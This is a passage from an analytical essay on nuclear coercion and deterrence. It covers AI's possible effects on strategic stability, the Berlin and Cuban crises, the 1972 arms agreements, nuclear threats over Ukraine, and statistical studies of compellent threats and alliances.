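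AI may also make intentions harder to read. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that AI systems will reflect the ideas of the governments that build them. Russian doctrine uses "strategic deterrence" to mean a mixture of military and other pressure applied continuously, in peace and war. A Western system built on a narrower idea of deterrence might interpret a Russian warning as preparation for an attack. Leaders would then have to guess both what the other government meant and what its software had advised. Zatsepina makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions, so this danger remains hypothetical.

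She also lists ways AI could help, including more reliable threat detection, better verification of arms control agreements, and simulations that help leaders understand an adversary's motives. She doubts that these will do much good, because they require transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust. That objection is fair for joint verification but less convincing for early warning, since a more reliable Soviet system in 1983 would have made both countries safer without any agreement between them. Better monitoring of troops and missile sites could also let a state check a rival's visible concessions without relying on its word, even if the software remained secret.

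Lonergan doubts that AI will have any single large effect on deterrence. She treats it as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to nuclear weapons, with different effects in intelligence, decision-making, weapons and hacking. AI may even make it harder to achieve the perfect surveillance that worries nuclear planners. She cites Edward Geist's argument that AI will be a "fog of war machine" because it will improve deception, which would help nuclear forces stay hidden.

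Lonergan also cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to be most useful for planning, supply and administration, and not to replace human judgment in battle. If they are right, the change in the bargaining example could be small. A challenger whose war cost fell only from 0.20 to 0.18 would raise its demand from 0.60 to 0.61 and the chance of war from 25 to 27.5 percent.

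## Historical cases from Berlin to Ukraine

Several governments have been through crises with nuclear weapons, but no two have yet faced one in which both had advanced AI. The records of the nuclear crises show what some leaders wanted, how much danger they thought they were in, and what they gave up to calm a rival or an ally.

### Khrushchev's demands over Berlin

West Berlin lay a hundred miles inside communist East Germany, and the United States, Britain and France kept troops there under agreements from the end of the Second World War. On November 27, 1958, Khrushchev demanded that they negotiate a German peace treaty and turn West Berlin into a demilitarized "free city". He threatened that if the talks made too little progress within six months, he would sign a treaty with East Germany alone and let it control the routes to the city. Selvage concludes in *Khrushchev's November 1958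 Berlin Ultimatum* that Khrushchev mainly wanted the West to recognize East Germany. He also wanted to counter West Germany's growing role in NATO.

Khrushchev didn't expect a war. On November 10 he told the Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, that there would be tension and some form of blockade, but "War will not result from it." Five years earlier, he explained, the Soviet Union could not reach the United States, but now its missiles could. According to Selvage, Khrushchev also believed that his nuclear threats during the 1956 Suez crisis had helped make Britain and France back down. But he wrongly predicted that Charles de Gaulle would not actively support West Germany. France took the hardest line of the three Western powers.

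By August 1961 Khrushchev sounded less certain. In remarks to Warsaw Pact leaders in the Wilson Center's *Excerpts from Khrushchev's Comments at Conference of First Secretaries* (1961), he still relied on Western leaders' common sense but admitted, "Of course we're running a risk." He called Kennedy an unknown quantity who might not control his own government. He almost missed John Foster Dulles, the late secretary of state, who in his view would go to the brink of war but never over it. He also wanted visible military preparations, because he thought the West would otherwise decide he was bluffing and press harder.

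Khrushchev was partly trying to keep what he already had. He told the same meeting that East Germany would collapse without help, and that West German troops would then advance to the Polish border. Poland had proposed a gentler way to ease some of these fears, a zone without nuclear weapons covering both German states, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Khrushchev's demand pushed that proposal aside, reportedly to Gomułka's shock.

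### Schelling's memorandum and Nitze's reply

The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. According to The American Prospect (1994), American intelligence found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place in 1961, while the United States had 185 and more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs. But Warsaw Pact armies surrounded West Berlin, so a Western force sent to reopen a blocked road to the city would probably have lost.

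In a memorandum on what to do next in the crisis, which Kennedy received on the weekend of July 21, 1961, Schelling argued that Soviet leaders would not believe an early threat of all-out nuclear war. He also saw little point in using nuclear weapons to win a battle in Germany, because the fighting would then either pause or grow into a general war. According to Gavin, Schelling wanted any nuclear use to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy". He thought Washington should choose the number of weapons and the targets to show how far it would go and on what terms it would stop. Gavin takes this to include a demonstration strike on Soviet territory with no military purpose. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, noted that the memorandum had made a "deep impression" on Kennedy.

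Paul Nitze, the assistant secretary of defense who led much of the planning for Berlin, thought limited nuclear use would fail. His biography, *America's Cold Warrior*, describes a White House meeting on October 10 at which Kennedy asked whether small nuclear attacks were likely to stay small. Nitze answered that they would greatly tempt the Soviet Union to launch a strategic strike. He argued that the United States should therefore seriously consider striking first, since it could then "in some real sense be victorious". In a 1983 interview that Gavin quotes, Nitze called such exchanges a "mug's game" because if one side used three weapons, the other might use six and then face twelve, until somebody decided to take advantage of a first strike.

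Schelling and Nitze both expected the Soviet Union to respond to American use of nuclear weapons by using its own. Schelling had written that Moscow was unlikely to let the United States set a precedent by being the only side to use them. But he thought the shared danger after the first exchange could push both sides toward a settlement, while Nitze thought it would push them toward an all-out attack.

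In the earlier example of surprise attack, the leader would strike first once he put the chance of a rival attack above 60 percent. A few nuclear explosions might raise his estimate from 10 percent to 70 percent. Schelling's plan was therefore most dangerous when a first strike offered a large advantage, as it did in 1961 because of American superiority.

Nine days after the White House meeting, American intelligence agencies finished an estimate of how Moscow would react to different kinds of nuclear use. They assumed that small-scale fighting over access to Berlin had already begun. The CIA's *Probable Soviet and Other Reactions to Certain US Military Measures* (1961) covers five cases.

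| American action | Soviet reaction the analysts expected |
|---|---|
| A nuclear or missile test as a demonstration | At most a similar demonstration, since Moscow might think Washington was bluffing |
| A strike on an isolated military target outside the Soviet Union | Some military reply, possibly nuclear |
| One strike on an isolated site in the Soviet Union | Most likely one nuclear strike on an isolated American or NATO site, with some chance of an all-out attack |
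| Strikes on Soviet troops or airfields in East Germany | Probably a nuclear counterblow and an offer to negotiate, but possibly an all-out attack |
| Strikes on all the forces threatening Western Europe, with a promise to stop there | Almost certainly an all-out attack |

The analysts' view of a single strike on Soviet soil partly supports Schelling. They thought the strike would convince Soviet leaders that Washington was ready to run much greater risks than previously believed, and that those leaders would probably want to negotiate. But they expected the Soviets to retaliate in kind first, and could not say whether the two sides would then agree on terms.

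The analysts were more pessimistic about a large strike. They thought that once about a hundred nuclear weapons had landed, an American promise to spare cities and go no further would have no effect. Nitze also wanted to hit the forces that could reach the United States, which might have limited the damage from a Soviet reply but would hardly have made one less likely. These were all American guesses about Soviet behavior, and the head of Air Force intelligence objected that the estimate would have been markedly different if it had considered strikes with more military value.

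Kennedy kept the nuclear options but put them late in the sequence of responses. In a letter from the White House (1961), he asked a senior commander for "a sequence of graduated responses" that would "maintain our rights and preserve our alliance". He never had to use most of these responses. The Wilson Center's *Notes on the Conversation of Comrade N.S. Khrushchev with Comrade W. Ulbricht* (1961) records the Soviet and East German leaders planning on August 1 to close the border inside Berlin. East German police closed it on August 13. Allied troops could easily have knocked down the first barriers, but even Nitze thought this too risky. On October 17 Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a treaty.

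Khrushchev changed part of the status quo when the Wall stopped East Germans from leaving through Berlin. He took something the West would not fight for, as a challenger can in the bargaining models. He failed to get Western troops out of the city, which Nitze credited to American nuclear superiority. But *America's Cold Warrior* points out that the American advantage had not changed much since 1958. That advantage hadn't stopped Khrushchev from starting the crisis, so it can't alone explain why he ended it.

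### Missiles in Cuba

Both superpowers wanted to change the status quo in Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 and was still trying to weaken Fidel Castro's government. In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to the island. That August, senior American officials told Kennedy that Soviet leaders might take more risks now that they had real nuclear strength, but would probably remain cautious.

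After a spy plane photographed the missiles in October, Kennedy and his advisers considered air strikes, an invasion and a naval blockade. According to History News Network's *This Is What It's Like in the White House*, Kennedy predicted on October 18 that if he bombed the sites, Khrushchev would "grab Berlin" and NATO allies would blame Washington for losing it. A planning paper from the same day, quoted in *America's Cold Warrior*, warned that an invasion of Cuba would also pressure Moscow to retaliate against American bases in Turkey. Europeans had lived with this kind of nuclear threat for years, so a war over Cuba would badly strain the alliance.

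Kennedy chose the blockade and kept the stronger measures in reserve. Nitze later explained that the advisers did not have to settle their argument, since they could try the least forceful option first and use a stronger one if it failed. In Powell's model, a challenger makes the same kind of choice, using less force to keep the nuclear risk down.

Kennedy also tried to reduce the risks he could not control. He worried that American officers in Turkey might fire their Jupiter missiles at the Soviet Union without his permission if they came under attack. When he asked for a new order forbidding this, Nitze replied that the Joint Chiefs had already dealt with it. Kennedy insisted, "Well, let's do it again, Paul." He was deliberately running some risk of war to get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, but he tried to make sure any further step would be his own decision.

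Kennedy didn't know how large the remaining risk was. Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, and *America's Cold Warrior* judges that they would probably have used them against an invasion. Kennedy had been briefed on these weapons, but he seems not to have grasped what they would do to American troops on the beaches. Nitze, who favored stronger action, was relying on Soviet leaders to back down in the face of superior force, and those troops would have been the first to suffer if he was wrong.

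On October 27 Kennedy offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles and let United Nations inspectors verify the removal. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey too, but that Moscow must not call it a trade. The Jupiters had little value to Washington. Nitze had told a colleague the day before, "We wanted to get rid of it before," but he feared that a trade would lead every other NATO country to think Washington would bargain away its security under pressure.

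Keeping the deal secret let Kennedy make a concession to Khrushchev without alarming American allies. The missiles added little to American influence, but publicly giving them up under threat might have reduced it a lot. This suggests that how much influence a state loses by reassuring a rival depends partly on who knows about the concession. The secrecy hurt Khrushchev, who could not show anyone that he had won something in return for retreating.

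The promise not to invade was a coercive assurance, and it was less secure than it looked. Castro refused to admit the inspectors. Within weeks Nitze was listing what the United States could still do to Cuba without breaking the pledge, including economic pressure and propaganda. In May 1963 he and a State Department colleague described how Washington could use the shooting down of an American plane to cancel the pledge. Kennedy did not adopt the idea, but if Soviet leaders had read the study, they would have had good reason to think they had gained very little by complying.

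Nitze always thought the United States had been too weak in the crisis and could have won without concessions. American superiority probably did help persuade Khrushchev to withdraw. But Kennedy made the threat and the concessions at nearly the same time, so no record can show whether the threat alone would have worked. A Soviet official told the American diplomat John McCloy, "You'll never do this to us again," and the American victory did make the Soviet Union less willing to accept inferiority.

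### What the allies wanted

In both crises, Washington had to consider what its allies would accept. In October 1961, intelligence analysts expected most NATO members to argue against using nuclear weapons over Berlin, and doubted that any European ally would approve nuclear strikes in East Germany beforehand. But the allies could not just stand aside. If they publicly opposed Washington, the Soviet Union might attack them anyway, and even if the crisis passed peacefully, their opposition might have wrecked the alliance that protected them. In Snyder's terms, they feared entrapment and abandonment at the same time.

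They therefore wanted to know what the plans were. A University of Toronto Libraries exhibit describes a NATO Council meeting in February 1962, drawing on the diplomat George Ignatieff's account. The plans for Berlin would show that NATO was willing to use force, but "all of the plans involved the risk of general war". Norway's representative asked whether NATO could use a nuclear weapon at all without Soviet nuclear retaliation. Planners kept the option anyway. A NATO (1962) paper from October 18, during the Cuban crisis, describes a demonstration explosion, close to what Schelling had proposed, that would do little damage but be visible to people on the ground.

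Consultation could make a nuclear threat less believable. *Memorandum From William Y. Smith to the President's Military Representative (Taylor)* reports McNamara's view that every head of government would want to know what conditions justified nuclear use. Reaching a decision would take time, so NATO would need conventional forces to hold out in the meantime. McNamara also expected that if Washington agreed to use nuclear weapons early, the allies would say they no longer needed to build up to thirty divisions.

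Stronger conventional forces worried the allies for another reason. They could make a small war less likely to turn nuclear, but they could also make the allies suspect that the United States never meant to use nuclear weapons to defend Europe. That suspicion was part of why Britain and France had built their own. In July 1962 Nitze told Kennedy that the pressure for a nuclear capability was very great in West Germany and Italy. Washington then proposed a Multilateral Force, a nuclear force that NATO members would run together, partly to satisfy West Germany.

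Giving West Germany more access to nuclear weapons could frighten Moscow, though. Gavin thinks West German interest in these weapons may have led the Soviet Union to start the Berlin crisis. In his account, the superpowers reached an unwritten understanding in 1963 that the United States would keep West Germany from getting its own bomb and the Soviet Union would stop pressing its demands on West Berlin. Governments abandoned the Multilateral Force, and in 1966 NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group, where allies without nuclear weapons could discuss plans for using American ones.

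This gave the allies a say without giving them the weapons. Washington had to share information and listen to objections, but the American president still decided whether to use American weapons. West Germany also stayed non-nuclear, which Washington badly wanted. Reassuring an ally reduced Washington's freedom of action here, but it's doubtful that it reduced American influence overall.

### The bargain of 1972

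In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which tightly limited defenses against long-range missiles, and an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years. By giving up any serious defense, each government accepted that it would remain vulnerable to the other's missiles.

The treaty limited both sides' power to coerce, because a state with working missile defenses can run more risk and press its rivals harder, as Powell showed. But in 1972 they probably had little to give up. Gavin writes that few American experts thought the Soviet defensive system, Galosh, would work, and the United States had cheap ways to overcome it. He suggests that Washington might have done better to let Moscow waste money on it.

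Richard Nixon, who signed the agreements as president, had little faith in the theory behind them. Gavin cites declassified records showing that Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and saw political advantages in acting "recklessly" in a crisis. Kissinger, then his national security adviser, said that political conditions, not arms races, had caused every crisis he knew of. After 1972 the United States spent enormous sums on accurate or stealthy weapons suited to attacking Soviet forces, including the MX missile and the B-1 bomber.

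Gavin concludes that Washington wanted both stability and a nuclear advantage, and that its alliances explain much of this. He quotes the historian James Cameron, who argues that keeping "some form of nuclear edge" reassured both nervous allies and critics at home. By continuing to seek an advantage, Washington gave up less influence, but it must also have made the agreements less reassuring to Moscow. In Kydd's terms, a state that hoped to gain an advantage could sign them as easily as one that didn't, because they did not limit improvements in accuracy.

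The agreements did not bring lasting good relations. Gavin notes that the understanding of 1963 came when the United States had overwhelming superiority, while détente collapsed after the superpowers had formally accepted vulnerability. He adds that Soviet generals unhappy with the treaty pressed Leonid Brezhnev to deploy the SS-20. This is good evidence that arms control was neither necessary nor sufficient for détente, but weaker evidence about whether the agreements made war less likely. Relations might have broken down in the late 1970s anyway, and a race to build missile defenses could have made the breakdown more dangerous.

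### Nuclear threats over Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 to change the status quo by force, and it used nuclear threats mainly to stop others from interfering. Early in the war, Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on what he called a "special combat duty regime", which most observers took as a warning to NATO to stay out. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the 2026 roundtable, reports that by autumn 2022 the Biden administration was seriously worried that Russia would use nuclear weapons on the battlefield.

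The same essay cites the political scientist Janice Stein, who argues that Putin deliberately made the probability of nuclear use hard to judge. In response, Washington signaled more clearly which advanced weapons it would not provide. It kept supporting Ukraine while testing what it could send, guided by its understanding of Russian nuclear doctrine. Withholding some weapons was a form of reassurance to Moscow, and Ukraine bore much of the burden because the weapons came later.

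Those limits loosened considerably. In mid-2022 President Joe Biden sent HIMARS rocket launchers, but only with rockets that reached about 50 miles, and he said the United States was not encouraging Ukraine to strike beyond its borders. In 2023 he agreed to send Abrams tanks, let allies transfer F-16 fighters, and supplied a shorter-range version of the ATACMS missile. In May 2024 he let Ukraine fire American weapons at targets just across the border from Kharkiv, and that November he allowed ATACMS strikes deeper inside Russia.

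Putin reacted to the November decision with more threats. He approved a revised doctrine under which Russia would treat an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack. Two days later Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile did not carry a nuclear warhead.

After Donald Trump returned to office, fear of escalation was no longer the only reason the United States limited its support for Ukraine. In March 2025 his administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week to press Ukraine to negotiate. That autumn he withheld Tomahawk cruise missiles, which could have reached Moscow. Ukraine built its own cruise missiles and heavy drones to replace the American weapons it could not get. As a result, American restraint reassured Russia less over time, and the United States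 had less say over what Ukraine attacked inside Russia.

Biden crossed one supposed red line after another, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But he chose the order and timing of those steps partly to avoid a nuclear response, so their safety doesn't prove that the threats were empty or that sending everything in March 2022 would have been safe. It is also unclear how much of the delay was due to Russian threats, since small stockpiles and the time needed for training slowed deliveries too.

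The threats more clearly succeeded in keeping NATO's own forces out of the fighting, if those forces would otherwise have joined it. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the new weapons in the war had not contributed to nuclear escalation by the spring of 2026. The essay offers the stability-instability paradox as one interpretation, in which Russia and the West do each other serious harm but stop short of using nuclear weapons.

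### Whether wars begin by accident

If crises never get out of hand, brinkmanship is a bluff and much of the work on strategic stability is about a danger that doesn't exist. Gavin doubts that accidents have caused many modern wars. He notes that true surprise attacks are rare, and that there were signs of an attack for months even before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Arms races don't always lead to war either. The most intense one of the mid-nineteenth century was between the British and French navies, and the two countries did not fight each other.

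July 1914 is the main test of the accident theory. In the theory's strongest version, no government wanted a general war, but each one's military preparations forced the others to respond until war could not be stopped. In a weaker version, the war could have stayed in the Balkans if military plans had not spread it. Gavin writes that most historians now see the war as the result of deliberate political decisions. He agrees with Trachtenberg that strategists should have asked what governments could have done politically, both in July and in the years before.

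The evidence against the strong version is persuasive. German leaders chose to support Austria-Hungary even though they knew Russia might fight. But they also hoped Russia would give way, as Fearon notes, and it didn't. They misjudged Russia's resolve. Leaders can make this mistake even when they decide everything themselves, and it is enough to make brinkmanship dangerous.

The weaker version also has some support. Germany's war plan called for a quick attack on France through Belgium, so a war that began over Serbia soon spread west and brought in Britain. This was partly a political failure, because political leaders had let their generals prepare only that plan, but by late July the plan left them few other choices. Gavin is right that better military technology would not have removed the quarrel, but different plans might have kept the war smaller.

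Historians have also found cases that came closer to a true accident. During the Cuban crisis, a bear got into a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signaling that war had begun. An officer realized the mistake before pilots took off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* takes the story from Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*. The pilots would have taken off believing they were at war, though several more things would have had to go wrong for a war to start.

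Wars before 1945 are weak evidence about this danger, because no government then had to decide within minutes whether to fire back. Gavin himself accepts that strategists had reason to worry about how much nuclear missiles shortened the time to decide. The absence of an accidental nuclear war is not very reassuring. If the chance of one had been 1 percent every year since the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, there would still have been about a 46 percent chance of avoiding one for the 77 years to 2026.

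### The trouble with famous crises

Historians study Berlin and Cuba because they were so frightening. Cases in which a government pressed a rival and quietly got its way attract less attention, so a list of famous crises can make pressure look more dangerous than it usually is. The list can also make pressure look less dangerous than it is, because it includes only crises that the world survived. If one of them had ended in nuclear war, there might be few historians left to write about it.

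The documents have their own biases. Khrushchev was asking for Gomułka's support when he told him there would be no war, and one of Gomułka's ministers replied that the policy was right as long as that was true. Because he wanted support, Khrushchev might have sounded more confident than he would have in private. Nitze described three weapons leading to six and then twelve in an interview more than twenty years later, but the 1961 record shows he already held the basic view.

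Historians could still refute the strict claim that changing the status quo always adds to war risk by showing a single case in which the risk did not rise. The Berlin Wall is a promising candidate, since East Germany built it on its own side and Western leaders left it standing. But Khrushchev had spoken of running a risk nine days before the border closed, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other near a crossing point that October.

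## Statistical studies of threats, arsenals and alliances

Political scientists have built several datasets covering military threats, crises between nuclear states, and alliances. These datasets include forgotten disputes as well as famous ones, which avoids some of the bias in the historical record. They can show how often states get what they want, but they rarely measure the risk of war that a state accepted in trying.

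### How often threats work

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which a state demanded a material change in the status quo and threatened force if the target refused. States sometimes made threats jointly, so the data contain 242 challenger-target pairs, or dyads. The target complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41 percent.

Other researchers have estimated that threats to defend an ally succeed 50 to 59 percent of the time. This fits Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence, but Sechser calls the comparison tentative. States make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances, and a deterrent threat can look successful when the other side never planned to attack. The measured success rate also depends on how researchers treat partial success. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which covers 1895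 to 1985, counts compromise as a separate outcome between success and failure.

Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those that spent less. Sechser suggests that a challenger's power raises the stakes for the target's reputation, which gives the target more reason to stand firm. Pauly's assurance dilemma offers a related explanation, in which a target that gives in to a strong state may expect to be punished or face more demands.

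Threats succeeded 50 percent of the time when the challenger also mobilized troops or held conspicuous maneuvers, and 12.5 percent of the time otherwise. This would make sense if a state has to make war harder to avoid before others believe its threats. But states may mobilize mainly over the issues they care about most, so targets may be responding to that determination rather than to the troops.

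The dataset leaves out threats made during wars, demands that a state only implied, and faits accomplis, in which a state takes what it wants without asking. It therefore counts the United States as a challenger for demanding that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, but doesn't count the Soviet Union as one for putting them there. These rules make the cases easier to compare, but they exclude some of the most important ways states change the status quo.

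Threats may also have become less likely to succeed. Dziubinski (2004), in *Compellence*, found that their success rate fell rapidly after the Second World War and stayed low through 2001, while states kept making threats about as often as before.

### Why success rates can mislead

A small example shows how much it matters that governments choose which threats to make. Suppose a government has ten disputes with its neighbors, and a threat has a 5 percent chance of success in the first, 15 percent in the second, and so on up to 95 percent in the tenth. The government gains 1 from a successful threat and loses 1.5 from a failed one, so a threat is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60 percent.

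The government therefore makes four threats, with an average success rate of 80 percent. The six it avoids have an average chance of success of 30 percent, and the best of them has only a 55 percent chance. An adviser who saw only the record of the first four might recommend a fifth without realizing that it would be less likely to succeed.

Now suppose an arsenal protects the government so well that it loses only 0.5 when a threat fails. Its neighbors are no more likely to give way, but a threat is now worthwhile if its chance of success is above one third. The government makes seven threats, and its success rate falls to 65 percent, but it can expect to win 4.55 disputes instead of 3.2. Someone comparing only the success rates would wrongly conclude that the arsenal had weakened the government.

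The number of failed threats also rises, from 0.8 to 2.45 on average. If some failures lead to war, the government has gained influence by accepting more war risk, even though its success rate has fallen. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva makes a similar objection to studies of military power, which is that strong states' threats might succeed no more often than weak states' even if strength helps in bargaining.

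A target that cares little about an issue may give way before anyone threatens it, so the threats that researchers observe fall on more stubborn targets. Fearon showed that such selection can also distort data on deterrence. A visible commitment to an ally, such as a treaty, discourages all but the most determined attackers, so among the crises that do occur, deterrence may appear to fail more often where there is a treaty.

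### Two answers about nuclear weapons

In January 2013, *International Organization* published two articles that disagreed about whether nuclear weapons help states get their way. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) studied crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. A later version of the analysis, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, estimates that superior states are more than ten times as likely as inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

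Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann compared threats by nuclear states with threats by other states and found no advantage for nuclear states. They give a fuller account in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides counted different things.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 dyads from 20 crises, all between nuclear states | 242 dyads from 210 threats, 49 with a nuclear challenger |
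| What makes a case | A threat to a state's basic values, limited time to respond and a raised chance of fighting | An explicit demand for change, backed by a threat of force |
| What counts as success | The state achieves its basic goals | The target meets every demand and the challenger uses no force |
| Main comparison | Larger arsenal against smaller | Nuclear challenger against non-nuclear |
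| Main result | The larger arsenal goes with victory | 20 percent success for nuclear challengers, 32 percent for others |

In 1964 Belgian paratroopers flew in American planes to rescue hostages from rebels in the Congo. The crisis data that Kroenig used record this as an American victory and, because the Soviet Union had denounced the operation, as a Soviet defeat. Sechser and Fuhrmann exclude the case because the United States had made no demand of the Soviet Union and received no concession from it.

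They also object to counting a military victory as a successful threat. Many studies treat the 1991 Gulf crisis as a win for the American-led coalition, which drove Iraq out of Kuwait. In their data it is a failure, because Iraq had rejected the demand to leave and the coalition had to fight. For the same reason, they reclassify the Soviet threat against Czechoslovakia in 1968, which Sechser had counted as a success in an earlier article, because the Czechoslovaks gave way only after minor combat.

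Both results could be correct. Kroenig's broader definition includes crises in which a state got its way by deterring its rival, and an arsenal may help a state keep what it has without helping it take anything new. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats are believable in self-defense, but doubt that a state would accept the enormous political damage from using nuclear weapons to gain disputed territory or change another country's policy.

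Their result held up when they counted warheads, allowed limited fighting or partial compliance, and dropped the years before 1945. After they adjusted for other differences between the cases, the estimated chance of success was 29 percent for a nuclear challenger and 41 percent for a non-nuclear one, but this gap could easily be due to chance. Nuclear challengers made a show of force 78 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for others, so there was little sign that nuclear weapons made states bolder.

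They considered whether nuclear states fail because they take on harder disputes, and found that these states were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership. But the type of demand is a crude measure of difficulty. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of their book, Kyle Beardsley points to a bias that arises earlier, when states decide whether to build nuclear weapons. Ambitious states, and states in dangerous places, are more likely to build them. If such states also have more stubborn enemies, the weapons could help them and still appear useless. He also questions how the book decides which state is the challenger, using Cuba as an example.

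Kroenig's study has a different weakness, its small sample. Each pair of states appears twice, once from each side, and one side's victory is often the other's defeat. The 52 observations therefore contain much less information than 52 separate crises would. Reclassifying a few crises could change the result.

### Later reanalyses

In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) object that neither study tests nuclear threats, because in most of the cases nobody threatened to use a nuclear weapon, even indirectly. By their count, nuclear threats backed a demand for change in 12 percent of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases with a nuclear challenger and 17 percent of Kroenig's.

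They searched for every such threat since 1945 and found only ten, in nine disputes. Three succeeded: the American threat of further atomic attacks on Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969, which brought China back to talks about their border. This short list depends on judgment. Sechser counts France's withdrawal from Suez in 1956 as a success for a Soviet threat, while Downes and Glaser think France very likely withdrew for other reasons.

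If the ten threats were independent, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent. No statistical method can give a precise answer from so few cases, so Downes and Glaser look at how each threat came about. When a dispute builds slowly, a state that sees a nuclear threat coming can back out. The states that remain are about equally determined and capable, and the outcome depends on what they learn about each other during the crisis. When the threat is a surprise, the target has not yet taken the nuclear balance into account, and a large nuclear advantage should help the state that makes the threat. In 1945, for example, Japan did not know the United States had the bomb until the Americans used it.

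The version published in *Security Studies* in June 2026, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, keeps this distinction. The distinction fits well with the bargaining models, in which an advantage that both sides already know about changes what they demand more than who wins a crisis. But the evidence that surprise helps comes from very few cases, and in one of them the target, Japan, was already losing a world war.

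Beardsley and Victor Asal found in 2009 that states did better in crises when only they had nuclear weapons, but lost most or all of this advantage when their opponents had them too. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev responded to the 2013 dispute in *Survivability not Superiority*, which emphasizes an arsenal's ability to survive an attack rather than its relative size. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that such studies disagree partly because nuclear crises don't all work the same way, so their average results depend on which crises they include.

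### Inferring a taste for risk from alliances

To test whether states that challenge the status quo are unusually willing to gamble, researchers need a measure of that willingness that doesn't rely only on the wars those states started. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita tried to infer it from alliances. In *The War Trap* (1981), he studied conflicts between states from 1816 to 1974 and argued that governments start wars when they expect to gain from them. He revised the theory and its measure of risk in a 1985 article.

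He reasoned that a state can choose allies that make it safer, so one that leaves itself more exposed than necessary must be willing to take risks. The method estimates how secure the state is with its actual alliances and how secure it would be with the safest and most dangerous possible sets. It then places the state on a scale from 1 (safest) to −1 (most exposed).

Suppose the state's security is 4, compared with 10 under the safest set and 2 under the most dangerous. The midpoint between those extremes is 6, and each extreme is 4 away from it. The state is 2 below the midpoint, so its score R is −0.5. The 1985 version converts the score into an exponent, (1 − R/3)/(1 + R/3), which is 1.4 here. The state would then value half a prize at 0.5 to the power 1.4, or about 0.38 of the whole, which makes it risk-acceptant in the strict sense. At the extremes the exponent is 2 or 0.5, which gives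 the same squares and square roots as in the earlier bargaining example.

Governments choose allies for many reasons besides their attitude to risk. A country that nobody wants to defend will appear risk-seeking, as will one that stays out of alliances to keep its freedom of action. The method also doesn't show that a state at the midpoint is neutral toward risk. Because the theory also uses alliances to estimate which states share interests, misinterpreting them can affect estimates of both what a government wants and how much risk it accepts.

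Bueno de Mesquita had used tau-b, a measure of the correlation between two rankings, to compare states' alliances. In *Tau-b or Not Tau-b* (1999), Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter showed that this correlation is different from the similarity of two states' alliances, and that tau-b can give misleading results. They proposed another measure, but it doesn't solve the problem of inferring a taste for risk from a choice of allies.

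These findings show that alliances are a poor way to observe leaders' attitudes to risk, but those attitudes may still be important. The bargaining models also showed that the first claim doesn't depend on leaders liking risk.

### What alliances promise

Alliances give better evidence of how the promises they contain affect conflict. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds used a dataset of treaty terms to study pairs of states in each year from 1816 to 1944, and whether one started a military dispute by threatening or using force against the other. Disputes were less likely when the potential target had allies who had promised to defend it, and more likely when the potential attacker had allies who had promised to join an attack or stay neutral.

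A study that only counted alliances would have mixed these effects together. Leeds's results suggest that a state can reassure an ally without encouraging aggression if it promises help only in defense. But states don't form alliances at random. They may seek allies when they expect trouble, which would make defensive alliances look less useful than they are, or attract partners only when they are already fairly safe, which would make them look more useful. Her data also end before the nuclear age.

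Jesse Johnson and Leeds later extended the analysis to 2000 and again found that states with defense pacts were attacked less often and were no more likely to start disputes. *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015), by Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers, compared the years before and after states formed defensive alliances and found no general deterrent effect. The disagreement is partly about whether to compare states with allies to states without them, or the same state before and after it gains an ally.

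Alliances that promise more than defense look more dangerous. Brett Benson separated alliances meant to protect the status quo from those that also support an ally trying to change it. The predicted probability of conflict was 249 percent higher with an unconditional promise of support for change. Only about a tenth of military alliances contained such a promise. States that already plan to press their neighbors presumably look for allies who will make one, so the promise itself may account for only part of the increase.

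Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015) examined whether allies had dragged the United States into conflict, the entrapment that Snyder described. It covered American military disputes from 1948 to 2010, when the United States had more than sixty alliances. Beckley found five possible cases of entrapment: two crises over Taiwan, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He thought the United States had other reasons to act even in these cases.

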